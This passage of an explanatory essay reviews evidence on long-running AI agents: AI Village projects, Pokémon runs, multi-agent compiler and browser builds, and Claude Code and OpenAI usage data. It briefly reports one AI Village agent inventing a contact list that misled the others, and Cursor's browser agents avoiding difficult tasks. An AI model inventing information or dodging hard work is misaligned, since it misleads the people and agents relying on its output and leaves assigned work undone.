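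AI Village, run by the group AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a common goal, and lets the public watch. Its first project, in spring 2025, was to raise money for charity. The agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days, with advice from viewers in the chat, and raised about $2,000. They set up a fundraising page and social media accounts, but made slow progress with ordinary websites. In the next project, they wrote a story and organised a reading of it in a San Francisco park. Twenty-three people came, and human volunteers helped on the day. Along the way, the agents lost time on a list of contacts that one of them had invented.

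These results are hard to interpret because viewers may have donated or come to the park out of curiosity about the agents. A group of people with no audience might have raised less. The invented contact list is more informative. In a shared chat, one agent's mistake becomes part of every other agent's input, so adding agents doesn't necessarily correct errors.

### Long games

Progress is easier to measure in a video game than in a charity campaign because the game records how far the player has got. In 2025, independent developers and AI companies had models play early Pokémon games, which take a person a few dozen hours to finish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 78 hours to get through a single cave and repeatedly returned to places it had already explored.

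Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 813 hours. An engineer unconnected with Google built the scaffold, which read information from the game's memory, kept a map and let the model call helper agents for puzzles and routes. He changed the scaffold during the run. A later run with the same family of models and a finished scaffold took about 406 hours, so much of the original delay came from the scaffold or from mistakes the engineer later learned to prevent.

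Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes two failures related to memory. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. It could also pursue an impossible goal for a long time because of false information in its notes. In one case, it spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in later versions of the game. The agent kept this goal too long because it had stored a mistake as fact.

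Both runs are old by the standards of 2026, and the models' training data included a great deal about Pokémon. Still, the runs showed by mid-2025 that an agent could make progress towards one goal for hundreds of hours, although a child could have finished the game much sooner.

### Coding projects that last for days

Two coding projects from early 2026 used many agents at once.

| | C compiler | Web browser |
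|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Cursor |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
| Duration | Two weeks | Nearly a week |
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds |
| Human help | A researcher wrote tests and adjusted the scaffold | Engineers designed the agents' roles |
| Result | 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system | More than a million lines of code that could display simple pages |

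Anthropic's agents built a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. A simple loop started a new session whenever an agent finished one. Each session began with no memory of the last, so the agents kept progress notes and wrote a file to mark which task they had taken. No single session lasted close to two weeks. The project stayed coherent because its state was recorded in the code, the notes and the test results.

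Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, put most of his effort into the tests and the working environment. When the agents began to compile Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files, so that each agent met different bugs in the rest. The agents carried out a very long series of actions, but a person had to notice that the work was no longer well divided and find a new way to divide it. This supports Cotra's point that dividing a project can itself be a substantial task.

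The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard sets, but it relied on GCC for a small part of starting up Linux, and the programs it compiled ran slowly. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, which suggests that the agents had trouble keeping a growing program consistent, even with an unusually good set of tests.

Cursor began its browser project with equal agents that coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they waited for one another, and they avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then made some agents planners and others workers, and had another agent judge whether to continue. It still needed to restart agents periodically to stop them drifting or becoming too narrowly focused. Developers who downloaded the code complained that many versions did not compile, so its million lines are poor evidence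 of success.

Compilers and browsers also have public specifications, large collections of tests and many existing examples in the models' training text. Few projects at ordinary companies have all three. These runs and the ten-day research project by Nijkamp and colleagues show what agents can do when a skilled person sets up the work for them. The runs are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed, because a company that had abandoned a similar project after three days would have had less reason to write about it.

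### How long agents work without interruption

Data from ordinary users avoids the problem of selecting only impressive projects. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked after each user message before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

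Most people seem to have used the agent for small jobs, far shorter than the task length METR measured for Claude models at the time. Turns are measured in clock time and METR's tasks in human working time, but 45 seconds is short by either measure. The longest turns grew fairly smoothly, without a jump at each new model. Anthropic took this as a sign that the increase came partly from users' growing trust and more ambitious requests, as well as from better models.

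Experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom but also stopped it more often. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users probably stopped checking every action and stepped in only when something looked wrong. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean the agent failed. Long turns are also an unreliable sign of success, because an agent stuck in a loop can run for 45 minutes.

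At OpenAI, total running time has grown much faster. In mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. This total combines the time of agents running in parallel, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running at once at their daily peak. Forty-six hours could be two agents working almost around the clock or 46 agents working for an hour each, and only the first would be evidence of long-term agency. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that the extra running time produces a matching increase in research.
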